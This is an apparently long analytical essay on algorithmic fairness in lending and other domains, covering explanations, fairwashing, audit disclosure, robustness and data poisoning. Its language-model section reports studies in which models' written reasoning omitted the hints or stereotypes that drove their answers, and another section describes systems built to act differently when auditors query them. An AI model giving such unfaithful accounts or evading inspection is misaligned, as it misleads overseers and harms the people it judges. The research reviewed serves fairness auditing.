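Some people reject weighing where basic rights are at stake. The European Commission's expert group excludes human dignity from balancing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains "red-line principles", under which its models should never facilitate critical and severe harms such as crimes against humanity. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left these principles unchanged. A weighted sum cannot represent such limits, because a high enough score elsewhere can always make up for a violation.

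The usual reply is to apply the prohibitions first and weigh only the options that remain. This works well when a right forbids a particular act. In medical ethics, advocates of principles can turn "justice" into a specific rule, such as a ban on using ethnicity or gender to decide who gets access to resources. Similarly, the lender can exclude any model that uses race as an input, however robust it is, before comparing the scores of the others.

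A prohibition works less well when the right concerns an outcome. Every realistic model refuses some people who would have repaid, and the rate of these refusals is rarely exactly the same in both groups. If any gap violated a right, the lender would have to reject even model A, with its gap of 1 point, and might have no model left to launch. Somebody therefore has to decide how large a gap counts as a violation, and they will probably consider how a stricter limit would harm other applicants. That brings back some of the weighing that the prohibition was meant to exclude.

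## Whether explanations and disclosure make systems fairer

A limit on unequal treatment is useful only if somebody can tell when a lender breaks it. If explanations and published information reliably expose unfairness, a lender that improves them is also working on fairness, as the integrated view suggests. Otherwise, the lender has to test fairness directly. Applicants may have a right to an explanation either way.

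Many writers expect explanations to make AI systems fairer. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of the 28 surveyed sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes from a literature review that explainable AI "strongly supports" fairness.

### Seven claimed benefits

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven kinds. They found objections to each:

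| Explanations are said to | A main objection |
|---|---|
| Help achieve fairness in general | Fairness has conflicting meanings, and a fully open model can still be unfair |
| Let people report on formal measures of fairness | A model can ignore a protected attribute and rely on a stand-in for it |
| Let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about causes and about who counts as similar |
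| Let people reduce unfairness | Removing information about groups can harm the people it was meant to protect |
| Inform people's judgment of fairness | A company can choose an explanation that hides the problem |
| Make people see a system as fairer | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| Let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common explanations lack the cues people need to spot unfair decisions |

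The second claim matters most to an auditor. Many of the articles check how much weight a model gives to race or sex and treat a low weight as a sign of fairness. Deck and colleagues answer that a low weight does not guarantee equal approval rates, because other columns in the data can stand in for race. A low weight is not necessary either, because the model may have to use group membership to produce equal approval rates if the groups' average scores differ.

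The fourth claim has a similar weakness. Some students can afford coaching and repeated attempts at a college entrance test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that ignores group membership will then treat everyone's score as if it came from the majority group.

Deck and colleagues conclude that many claims that explanations make systems fairer are vague, lack a moral argument for the kind of fairness involved, or overstate what the methods can do. They still regard explanations as one tool among many. They ask anyone who makes such a claim to state which method helps, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and who benefits.

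Explanations can reveal unfairness that approval rates hide. Suppose a model treats group 1 too harshly because of postcodes and too generously because of occupations, and the two errors cancel out. Approval rates are equal, but individual applicants still gain or lose for bad reasons. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test for this. An auditor calculates how much each factor contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's groups from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently.

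The test is strict and may flag even a rule that is the same for everyone. If group 1 earns less on average, income will contribute differently to its members' scores, and the second model may detect this difference. An auditor would still have to decide whether the difference is justified. The test also assumes that the contributions are accurate, but a dishonest lender has reasons to make them inaccurate.

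### Explanations that hide unfairness

A company can give a misleading explanation without lying. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favors one demographic group without justification. The bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant either that she would have received the loan if she had belonged to that group, or that she would have received it with double the income. The second explanation conceals the discrimination, and she has no way of knowing that the bank could have given the first.

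Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated this kind of choice. They started with an unfair model whose workings were hidden, and searched for a short list of if-then rules that imitated its decisions but looked fairer. The search looked for lists with low values of

$$(1-\beta)\,m + \beta\,u + \lambda K$$

where $m$ is the share of decisions on which the list disagrees with the model, $u$ is the list's own gap in favorable decisions between the groups, and $K$ is the number of rules. Raising $\beta$ makes the list look fairer but copy the model less closely, and $\lambda$ penalizes long lists.

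In one test, the hidden model used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Its rates of favorable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best list of rules agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions, but its gap was only 5.8 points. On data about reoffending in Florida, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the model and 8 for the list, though the list agreed with only 74.8% of the model's decisions.

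Explaining one decision at a time made the deception easier. The team looked at 2,634 women with unfavorable census predictions, and for each woman it could find a set of rules that gave the same result as the model and showed no gap among similar people.

An auditor could check how often an explanation agrees with the model. Agreement of 74.8% should raise suspicion, but 90.8% might not, since honest simplifications also differ from the model in some cases. In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading explanations can also fit people who were not in the original data and transfer to other models. They expect such explanations to be hard to detect in practice.

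It might seem safer for the auditor to produce the explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that this can fail too. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for estimating how much each factor contributed to a decision. Both make altered copies of a person's data and watch how the model responds. Many of the copies are unrealistic, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job, so a dishonest company can train its system to recognize them:

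$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real person} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased rule, $\psi$ is a harmless one, and $e$ is the system that the company submits for inspection. The system applies the biased rule to real applicants but mostly uses the harmless one when the explanation method queries it.

Slack and colleagues tested rules that were as biased as possible, with decisions based only on race or gender. One of their three datasets covered 1,000 loan applicants in Germany, whom the rule sorted by gender. Once the rule was disguised, LIME ranked the size of the loan payments relative to income as the main factor for 91% of the applicants tested. SHAP stopped ranking gender first for 85% of them. On the other two datasets, which concerned race, a similar disguise worked against LIME in every case and against SHAP in 84%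 of cases on one dataset and 100% on the other.

The system disguised against SHAP matched the biased rule on only 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset, so the company would have had to discriminate somewhat less. Researchers have since proposed defenses, including *SHLIME* (2025). But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, still holds that methods of this kind cannot reliably certify a model's fairness when the auditor sees only its inputs and outputs.

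Counting the decisions for each gender would have exposed the bias in these experiments. A rule that depends on gender alone approves everyone of one gender and nobody of the other, which is obvious from the decisions on real applicants. Anyone with the decisions and each person's sex could find the 13-point gap in the census model just as easily. To hide the bias from such a count, the company would have to change the decisions or falsify the records.

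### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Explanations given honestly can also mislead. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the fidelity of explanations separately for each group, where "fidelity" is how closely an explanation reproduces a model's decisions. They tested four explanation methods on four datasets, covering incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants.

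The worst result came from a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. For one racial group, LIME's fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below its average for all students. On the income data, its fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points when it explained a neural network, but by only 2.4 points when it explained a simpler model. The minority group did not always get the worst explanations.

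Balagopalan and colleagues also proved how such errors distort a check of fairness. Let $G_B$ be the model's approval rate for group 1 minus its rate for group 0, and let $G_E$ be the same difference according to the explanation. If $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the amounts by which the explanation overstates approvals in each group, then

$$G_E - G_B = \epsilon_1 - \epsilon_0$$

The hypothetical lender from earlier sections approves 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. If an explanation implies approval rates of 66% and 48%, it understates the first by 4 points and overstates the second by 8, which makes the gap look like 18 points instead of 30. An error of the same size and direction in both groups would have left the gap unchanged.

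The team then trained the explanations to improve on the cases they got wrong. This narrowed LIME's gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but did not close them. Giving every group equal weight in the training data did little to improve another type of explanation. For now, a lender that relies on explanations has to check the fairness of both the explanations and the model.

### Whether people correct unfair decisions

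Explanations might still help if they led loan officers to overrule a model when it is biased. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reported an early experiment with more than 160 online workers, which found that some styles of explanation were better at revealing unfairness throughout the model and others at revealing unequal treatment in particular cases. The experiment measured people's judgments about a system rather than their decisions.

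In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) measured people's decisions by asking 600 participants to read 14 short biographies and judge whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Each biography came with an AI recommendation, which was right eight times and wrong six times. All six mistakes followed gender stereotypes, as the AI labeled female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors.

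One group of participants saw no explanation. Another saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". Everyone saw the same recommendations.

Neither explanations that showed gendered words nor those that showed job-related words made people significantly more accurate. Participants who saw gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, according to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*. The extra overrides were no better at catching mistakes, but they countered gender stereotypes, so the error rates for men and women moved closer together. Job-related words had the opposite effect and widened the gap.

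The apparent gain in fairness in the first result came only from people redistributing the errors. They disagreed with the AI when they saw a suspicious word, whether or not the AI was right. A biased model that relied on words that seemed acceptable would have reassured them.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested that possibility with loans. Its 350 participants predicted whether applicants would repay on time, with advice from a biased model that made favorable predictions for women at about two thirds the rate it did for men. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and attending a women's college made a favorable prediction from the model less likely.

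Explanations helped participants notice the bias when gender was listed, but not when the bias worked through the university. In both cases, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalize the model's unfair predictions.

The researchers then told participants that the model had failed a common test, which requires a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. They also told some of them which colleges were associated with women. These disclosures did not significantly change the fairness of people's decisions without explanations, but with explanations, participants accepted more women.

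This is the best experimental support here for combining the properties, because disclosure and explanation together had an effect that neither had alone. But the useful disclosure was the result of a direct fairness test, so someone had to measure the bias before the explanations could help anyone act on it. The participants were online workers who judged ten applications at a time, and experienced loan officers might respond differently.

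### What a simpler model can cost

Some critics of after-the-fact explanations would instead use a model simple enough to read. People can then see its rules directly, without a separate explanation that might misrepresent them, but the model may leave out relevant differences between applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that such omissions can reduce both accuracy and equity.

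Their theorem concerns a decision-maker who ranks people by their expected results and accepts as many as resources allow. A simple model sorts people into coarse pools and treats everyone in a pool alike. The theorem assumes that one group is disadvantaged, with its members less common among the types of people with the best prospects. Under these conditions, there is always a more complex rule that chooses better candidates and accepts more people from the disadvantaged group.

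In a hypothetical case, a lender has 2,000 applicants and money for 800 loans. Two facts determine an applicant's chance of repaying, and group membership makes no further difference:

| Credit history | Rent | Chance of repaying | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | On time | 90% | 540 | 60 |
| Short | On time | 80% | 240 | 160 |
| Long | Late | 30% | 80 | 120 |
| Short | Late | 20% | 140 | 660 |

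A simple model that looks only at credit history approves the 800 people with a long one. On average, 75% of them repay. But the 400 people with a short history who pay their rent on time have an 80% chance of repaying, and 40% of them are in group 1, against 22.5% of the people with a long history. The lender would do better on both counts if it approved those 400 first and filled the other 400 places by lot from the people with a long history:

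| Rule | Loans repaid | Borrowers from group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history only | 600 | 180 |
| Short history with rent on time first, then long history by lot | 620 | 250 |
| Highest chance of repaying first | 700 | 140 |

The most accurate rule, in the last row, gets the most loans repaid but accepts the fewest people from group 1. The theorem guarantees that some complex rule beats the simple one on both measures, but not that the lender will use it. A lender that cares only about repayment will choose the most accurate rule instead.

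Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that simplifying a model creates an incentive to discriminate. In this example, a lender that knows both credit history and rent records gains nothing by asking about group membership. If the model ignores rent records, the lender does gain by asking, because group membership then serves as a crude substitute for them. Among people with a long credit history, about 82% of group 0 would repay but only 50% of group 1.

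The result applies to models that group together people who really differ. A readable points table that includes every relevant fact at the right weight loses nothing, so the theorem doesn't show that all interpretable models are unfair. It also doesn't apply to explanations that leave a model's decisions unchanged. The theorem does give lenders a reason to compare any simple model with a more detailed one before assuming the simple one is harmless.

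### Reasons given by language models

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. This looks like the explanation that other models lack, but early evidence was discouraging. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 ambiguous questions about two people, one of whom fitted a social stereotype. Each question had two versions, with a weak piece of evidence moved from one person to the other.

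A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer when the evidence changed. Instead, the models often gave the stereotyped answer both times, justifying it with different details and never mentioning the stereotype. Each explanation seemed reasonable on its own, and only comparing the two revealed the problem.

Models that reason at length before answering can still leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, so these figures may not hold for the systems that lenders might use now.

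Hiring provides a more direct test of fairness. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several language models to screen résumés that differed only in signs of race and gender. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this, but when the researchers found and neutralized the internal signals associated with race and gender, the difference usually fell below 1%.

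Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the comparison. Their method generates possible factors that might sway a model, changes each one in the input, and flags those that affect decisions but do not appear in the model's stated reasons. In tests on hiring, university admissions and loan approval, it found influences such as an applicant's fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

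All of these studies identified what influenced a model's answer by changing the input and checking how the answer changed. A lender could test a model the same way, by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one detail. Stated reasons can still provide useful leads, since a forbidden factor among them is strong evidence of bias. The absence of such a factor is much weaker evidence of fairness, because a biased model can also produce reasons that don't mention one.

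### New York City's audit law

Disclosure might make systems fairer through public pressure even if individual explanations do not. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

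The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the hypothetical lender were an employer with the same rates, 70% and 40%, its ratio for group 1 would be 0.57. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that figure and comply, although it might still break other laws against discrimination.

For Wright, Muenster and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report could therefore mean that an employer was breaking the law, used no such tool, or had decided the law did not apply.

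Enforcement did not make up for this. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The law produced little disclosure, so these findings can't show whether disclosure would have made hiring fairer. An employer with a bad result also has a motive to decide that its tool is not covered, so the published reports may come mostly from employers with good results. That would make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

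Disclosure has worked better when outsiders did the testing. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up on a public audit that had named three companies whose software often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. The companies could not avoid that audit by deciding that it did not apply to them. Within about a year, all three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison is small and not randomized, but it suggests that publishing results can lead a company to change its system when the results name the company and measure a specific failure.

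### When applicants game disclosed criteria

Publishing a model's criteria can make its decisions less fair. Suppose the lender announces that applicants score much higher if their credit-card balance is zero in the month they apply. Some likely defaulters can borrow from relatives to clear the balance for that month, then run it up again. If 100 likely defaulters in each group fall just below the cut-off, and 60 of those in group 0 can borrow this way but only 15 of those in group 1 can, the lender approves 75 more bad loans, 60 of them to group 0.

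The lender responds by raising the cut-off, which excludes 100 good payers in each group who had just passed. Suppose that, as before, 60% of them in group 0 and 15% in group 1 can use the trick to get back above the cut-off. The lender then wrongly refuses 40 more good payers in group 0 and 85 more in group 1, even though everyone received the same information.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, analyzed this problem mathematically. When gaming costs one group more, a decision-maker who expects it will reject some qualified people in that group and accept some unqualified people in the other. Helping the disadvantaged group pay for the gaming doesn't always solve the problem and can leave both groups worse off.

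The harm depends on which criteria the lender discloses. If it says that a year of payments on time will raise the score, people who follow the advice may become better borrowers. But clearing a balance for a month raises the score without lowering the risk of default. Error rates for each group are even safer to disclose, because an applicant can't use them to raise a score. So the lender can publish its fairness results in full, even if it withholds its exact scoring rules.

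### What would settle the question

The evidence so far favors testing fairness directly over relying on explanations. Comparing approval and error rates exposed biases that explanations concealed, and changing the inputs to language models revealed influences that the models left out of their stated reasons. Explanations may be more useful where equal rates hide unequal treatment, or where someone needs to find the cause of a known gap. It is not yet known how much they add in those cases, because few experiments have compared them with a good set of test results.

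A decisive experiment would ask professional auditors to examine models with planted biases and a control set without them. Some of the biased models would use a protected attribute openly, others would use a stand-in for that attribute, and others would have equal approval rates that mask unequal treatment. One set of auditors would see each model's results broken down by group, a second would see explanations of its decisions, a third would see both, and a fourth would see only its overall accuracy. The researchers would count the biases found and the false alarms, then let the auditors request changes and measure whether the models' decisions became fairer.

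If auditors found 60% of the biases using results by group, and 75% when they also had explanations, the experiment would need about 150 independent audits under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An improvement of that size would support the integrated view, especially if it also appeared when companies tried to mislead the auditors. If explanations added nothing, or mainly made auditors more confident, lenders should spend the money on better fairness tests instead.

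Testing the effect of disclosure requires a different study. A city could phase in a duty to publish results, choosing at random which employers go first. It would collect hiring data from all employers, including those that say their tools are exempt. If gaps narrowed sooner among the employers that published first, the city would have evidence that disclosure itself made hiring fairer.

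## Whether robustness helps or harms fairness

A fairness test measures a loan model at one moment. The result may change if the lender retrains the model to resist manipulation by brokers, if someone tampers with the loan records, or if a recession changes who applies. Robustness covers all three situations, and its effect on fairness differs between them.

*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter an input to a trained model, from poisoning attacks, which add malicious records to the training data.

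### How resistance to altered inputs moves a threshold

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs altered to fool it, reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. A class is a category the model has to recognize, such as "cat" or "good payer". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that the harder class loses accuracy when the data form two bell curves of different widths.

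Suppose the lender's model reduces each application to a single number. Defaulters' numbers cluster around −2, with a standard deviation of 1. Good payers are more varied, so their numbers spread around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Both classes are equally common, and the lender approves everyone above a threshold. For means of $-\mu$ and $\mu$ and standard deviations of 1 and $K$, the threshold with the fewest errors is the point between the means where the two curves cross:

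$$t(\mu) = -\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,\mu + \frac{K}{K^2-1}\sqrt{4\mu^2 + 2(K^2-1)\ln K}$$

With $\mu=2$ and $K=2$, the threshold is −0.34. Good payers are the harder class because more of their wide curve falls on the wrong side of it.

Now suppose that an attacker can shift any application by up to $\epsilon = 0.5$ in whichever direction causes a mistake. In the worst case, every defaulter moves up by 0.5 and every good payer moves down by the same amount, so the lender should choose its threshold as if the means were −1.5 and 1.5. The new threshold is $t(\mu-\epsilon)$, or −0.08. It is higher than the old one because 0.5 is half a standard deviation for defaulters but only a quarter for good payers. After the attack, defaulters therefore outnumber good payers near the old threshold, and the lender raises it to reject them. Good payers who fall between the old and new thresholds lose their loans.

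Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that fairness pulls the threshold the other way. They define fairness as equal error rates, which the lender achieves by putting the threshold the same number of standard deviations from each mean, at −0.67. The three thresholds have these effects:

| Aim | Threshold | Defaulters approved | Good payers refused | Average error | Average error under attack |
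|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Fewest errors under attack | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 14.6% |
| Equal error rates | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.1% |

The attack-resistant threshold lowers the average error under attack by only half a point, but it widens the gap between the classes from about 7 points to 12. The average error on unaltered applications hardly changes, while the gap grows by two thirds, so adversarial training can widen gaps without making a model much worse overall.

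But the gap in this example is between good payers and defaulters, and none of the lender's fairness measures requires equal error rates for those two classes. The higher threshold becomes unfair to group 1 if more of that group's good payers have numbers just below it, perhaps because they have shorter credit histories. The proof by Tran and colleagues has the same limit because it treats the class and the protected group as the same thing, so it does not show that equalized odds must make a lending model easier to attack.

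### What happened with photographs

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks that sort small color photographs into ten classes. The training data contained equal numbers of each class, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the result:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error after ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Error after adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
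| Error under attack after adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Under attack, the ordinary network got every photograph in these classes wrong. Adversarial training therefore helped cats least and cost them most.

Xu and colleagues also tried to correct the problem with a method that monitors each class during training. When a class falls too far behind the average, the method counts its errors more heavily, trains on larger alterations of its examples, or does both. With both corrections, the worst class's error under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average error on unaltered photographs rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

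On a second dataset, of house numbers, the same method had no such drawback. It cut the average error from 9.4% to 7.7% and the worst class's error from 19.8% to 12.8%, and it also reduced both errors under attack. The original network was therefore not on the Pareto frontier, and at least some of the apparent trade-off came from how the team had trained it.

*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) considered both how easily an attacker can push examples out of each class and which classes they end up in, and reported a significant improvement. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still judged the fairness of adversarially trained models unsatisfactory, despite the gains from earlier methods.

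Tran and colleagues tested the reverse effect, how fairness affects robustness, on photographs of faces. They penalized networks for unequal errors between groups. Stronger penalties brought the average photograph closer to the boundary between two answers, so a small alteration could overturn more of the correct answers. Errors caused by such alterations were up to 9% higher than in networks trained without the penalty.

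Part of the cause is that ordinary training penalizes an example more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few hopeless cases can drag the boundary toward them. Tran and colleagues capped the penalty:

$$\ell = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\, 1 - y f(x)\right)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, 1 or −1, and $f(x)$ is the model's score. The cap made fair models less vulnerable, though Tran and colleagues still think some conflict is unavoidable.

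### Poisoned records and small groups

Fairness can also conflict with robustness to poisoning, where an attacker adds bad records to the training data. A fairness constraint makes a training algorithm give a small group's results as much weight as a large group's. Each record from the small group then has more influence on the model, including any bad record the attacker adds to that group.

A formula from Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, shows how much group size matters. Let $\alpha$ be the share of records that an attacker controls, and let $r$ be the share of all genuine records that come from good payers in one group. The attacker can change the apparent approval rate of those good payers by at most

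$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha}$$

An attacker who controls 1% of the records can move the rate by 2 percentage points when $r$ is 50%, but by 17 points when $r$ is 5%. A lender that insists on equal opportunity might then change its model to close a gap that exists only in the poisoned data.

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, measured the effect on records of criminal defendants. Their fair models had to satisfy equalized odds, at least approximately, between Black and white defendants. In one test, the attacker could add one record for every ten clean ones, and could choose which records to add but not change them. The table gives the gap in error rates on new, clean data, using the most damaging attack of this type on each model:

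| Largest gap allowed in training | Gap without attack | Gap after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21 points | 26 points |
| 10 points | 11 points | 29 points |
| 1 point | 6 points | 37 points |
| None | 7 points | 53 points |

The stricter the fairness constraint, the less fair the model was after the attack. Adding the same number of randomly chosen records left the gap at 13 points or less in the constrained models, so the damage came from which records the attacker chose. In the strongest attack, most of the added records belonged to the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common outcome. The constrained models also lost more accuracy than the unconstrained ones, mainly on white defendants, because they equalized error rates partly by doing worse on the majority.

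The size of these effects may not carry over to a real lender. The attacker knew the clean data and the type of model. Chang and colleagues also removed the hardest cases from the clean training and test data and made those cases available to the attacker.

A better algorithm might resist these particular attacks, but Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that there are limits no algorithm can beat in the worst case. Let $P_0$ be the smaller group's share of the population. For some learning problems, an attacker has at least an even chance of widening the gap in approval rates by

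$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0},\, 1\right\}$$

or more, while the model remains as accurate as possible. An attacker who controls 1% of the records can add 5 points to the gap if the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, and 25 points if it makes up 2%.

Proofs of this kind use two situations that call for different rules. The attacker adds records that make the data from both look identical, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. The limit applies to algorithms with or without a fairness constraint, so it shows that fairness is fragile when groups are small, not that constraints are a mistake.

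An attack that leaves accuracy intact is particularly hard to notice. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) showed that a small share of crafted records could make a range of models treat a protected group unfairly while maintaining overall performance. A lender that monitored only its default rate could miss such an attack for years.

Fairness constraints can also correct for bad training data when there is no attacker. Chang and colleagues describe a result by Blum and Stangl for data that underrepresent one group or systematically mislabel its members. Given unlimited data and a separate rule for each group, a lender that required equal opportunity could recover the rule that is most accurate on the true population. The same constraint can therefore correct for past prejudice in the records, but it can also give more influence to someone who poisons the data.

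### Letting chance decide some cases

Blum and colleagues replied to the pessimistic proofs by allowing randomized decisions. The lender follows its usual rule with probability $1-p$. Otherwise it ignores the application's contents and approves it with probability $q$. Both $p$ and $q$ can differ between groups. The lender can then correct an apparent gap by changing a few decisions at random, whereas an algorithm limited to fixed rules might have to switch to a much worse one.

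How much this helps depends on the measure of fairness:

| Fairness requirement | Accuracy that an attacker can destroy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity, or calibration within each group | At most an amount proportional to $\alpha$ |
| Equal opportunity | At most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
| Equalized odds, equally reliable approvals, or the lowest error for the worst-off group | A large fixed amount, even for small $\alpha$, if one group is small enough |

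If $\alpha$ is 1%, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ is 10%, so the first two rows can differ greatly. Under demographic parity, an attacker can cause a loss of the same order as with no fairness constraint.

Equal opportunity is harder to protect. Suppose a lender approves 95% of good payers in both groups, and an attacker adds a few records that make the small group's approval rate look like 100%. To bring that rate back down, the lender would have to find those few records among thousands. It may be easier to match it by approving nearly everyone in the large group, including many defaulters. Under equalized odds, the attacker can distort both of the small group's error rates, and the lender has to match them in the large group.

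Blum and colleagues point out that, with randomization, overall accuracy can stay high even when the useful information about the smaller group has almost disappeared. The lender could then be deciding that group's applications largely by chance, and it could not give an applicant whom it refused at random any reason based on her file. The method also uses different rules for the two groups, which may be unlawful when group membership is a protected attribute.

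### Fair at one hospital and unfair at another

A model that is fair at one site can become unfair at another, even without an attacker. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston dataset, then tested them on X-rays from other sites in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They compared how often the models missed disease in patients of different ages, races and sexes.

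A model's accuracy in Boston was a good guide to its accuracy at other sites, but its fairness did not transfer as reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnostic task and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the link was positive but weak. For fluid around the lungs, fairness between age groups carried over almost perfectly, so a study that tested only that combination could have suggested that fairness always transfers.

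Yang and colleagues also traced where a new gap comes from. If $G$ is the difference between two groups' error rates and $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_1$ are the changes in each group's rate at the new site, then

$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{old}} + (\Delta_1 - \Delta_0)$$

In one case, they moved a model from a California dataset to the Boston one. In California, the rates at which it wrongly reported sick women and sick men as healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

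Using only the first hospital's data, Yang and colleagues picked, from the sufficiently accurate models, the one whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, race or sex. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and characteristic, this led to smaller gaps on average than picking the model with the smallest gap at the first hospital. This is probably because such models rely less on demographic shortcuts, which can work at one hospital but fail at another. The rule has exceptions, because sex is a real cause of risk for some diseases, such as breast cancer.

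Reviews of accuracy also find that performance can fall at new sites, though this evidence does not measure gaps between groups. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, on data from other sites. Equipment may be part of the cause. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* describes a kidney-tumor model that performed worse on other manufacturers' scanners than on GE scanners. If one group of patients mostly attended clinics with the other scanners, the model would perform worse for that group.

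### Training for the worst-off group

For one kind of distribution shift, robustness and fairness can be the same goal. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, considered what happens when the mix of known groups changes. If $L_g$ is the model's average loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ is that group's share of the future population, the worst possible loss is

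$$\max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g = \max_g L_g$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. If the lender's model is wrong about 5% of group 0 and 12% of group 1, its overall error will be between 5% and 12% for any mix of applicants. The worst case, 12%, occurs when all applicants come from group 1. Lowering the error for group 1 therefore helps the worse-off group and protects the lender against a change in who applies.

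Sagawa and colleagues first found that training large networks to do better on the worst-off group made little difference on two of their three datasets. The networks had memorized their training examples, so training error was near zero for every group, which left no worst-off group to improve. The method worked once the team limited how closely a network could fit the training data.

In one test, a network had to tell whether celebrities in photographs were blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a network could do well by associating blond hair with women. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.8% on new photographs, but only 41.1% for the worst-off group. The worst-group method with a strong limit on fitting lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points, to 93.5%, and raised the worst-off group's accuracy by more than 45 points, to 86.7%.

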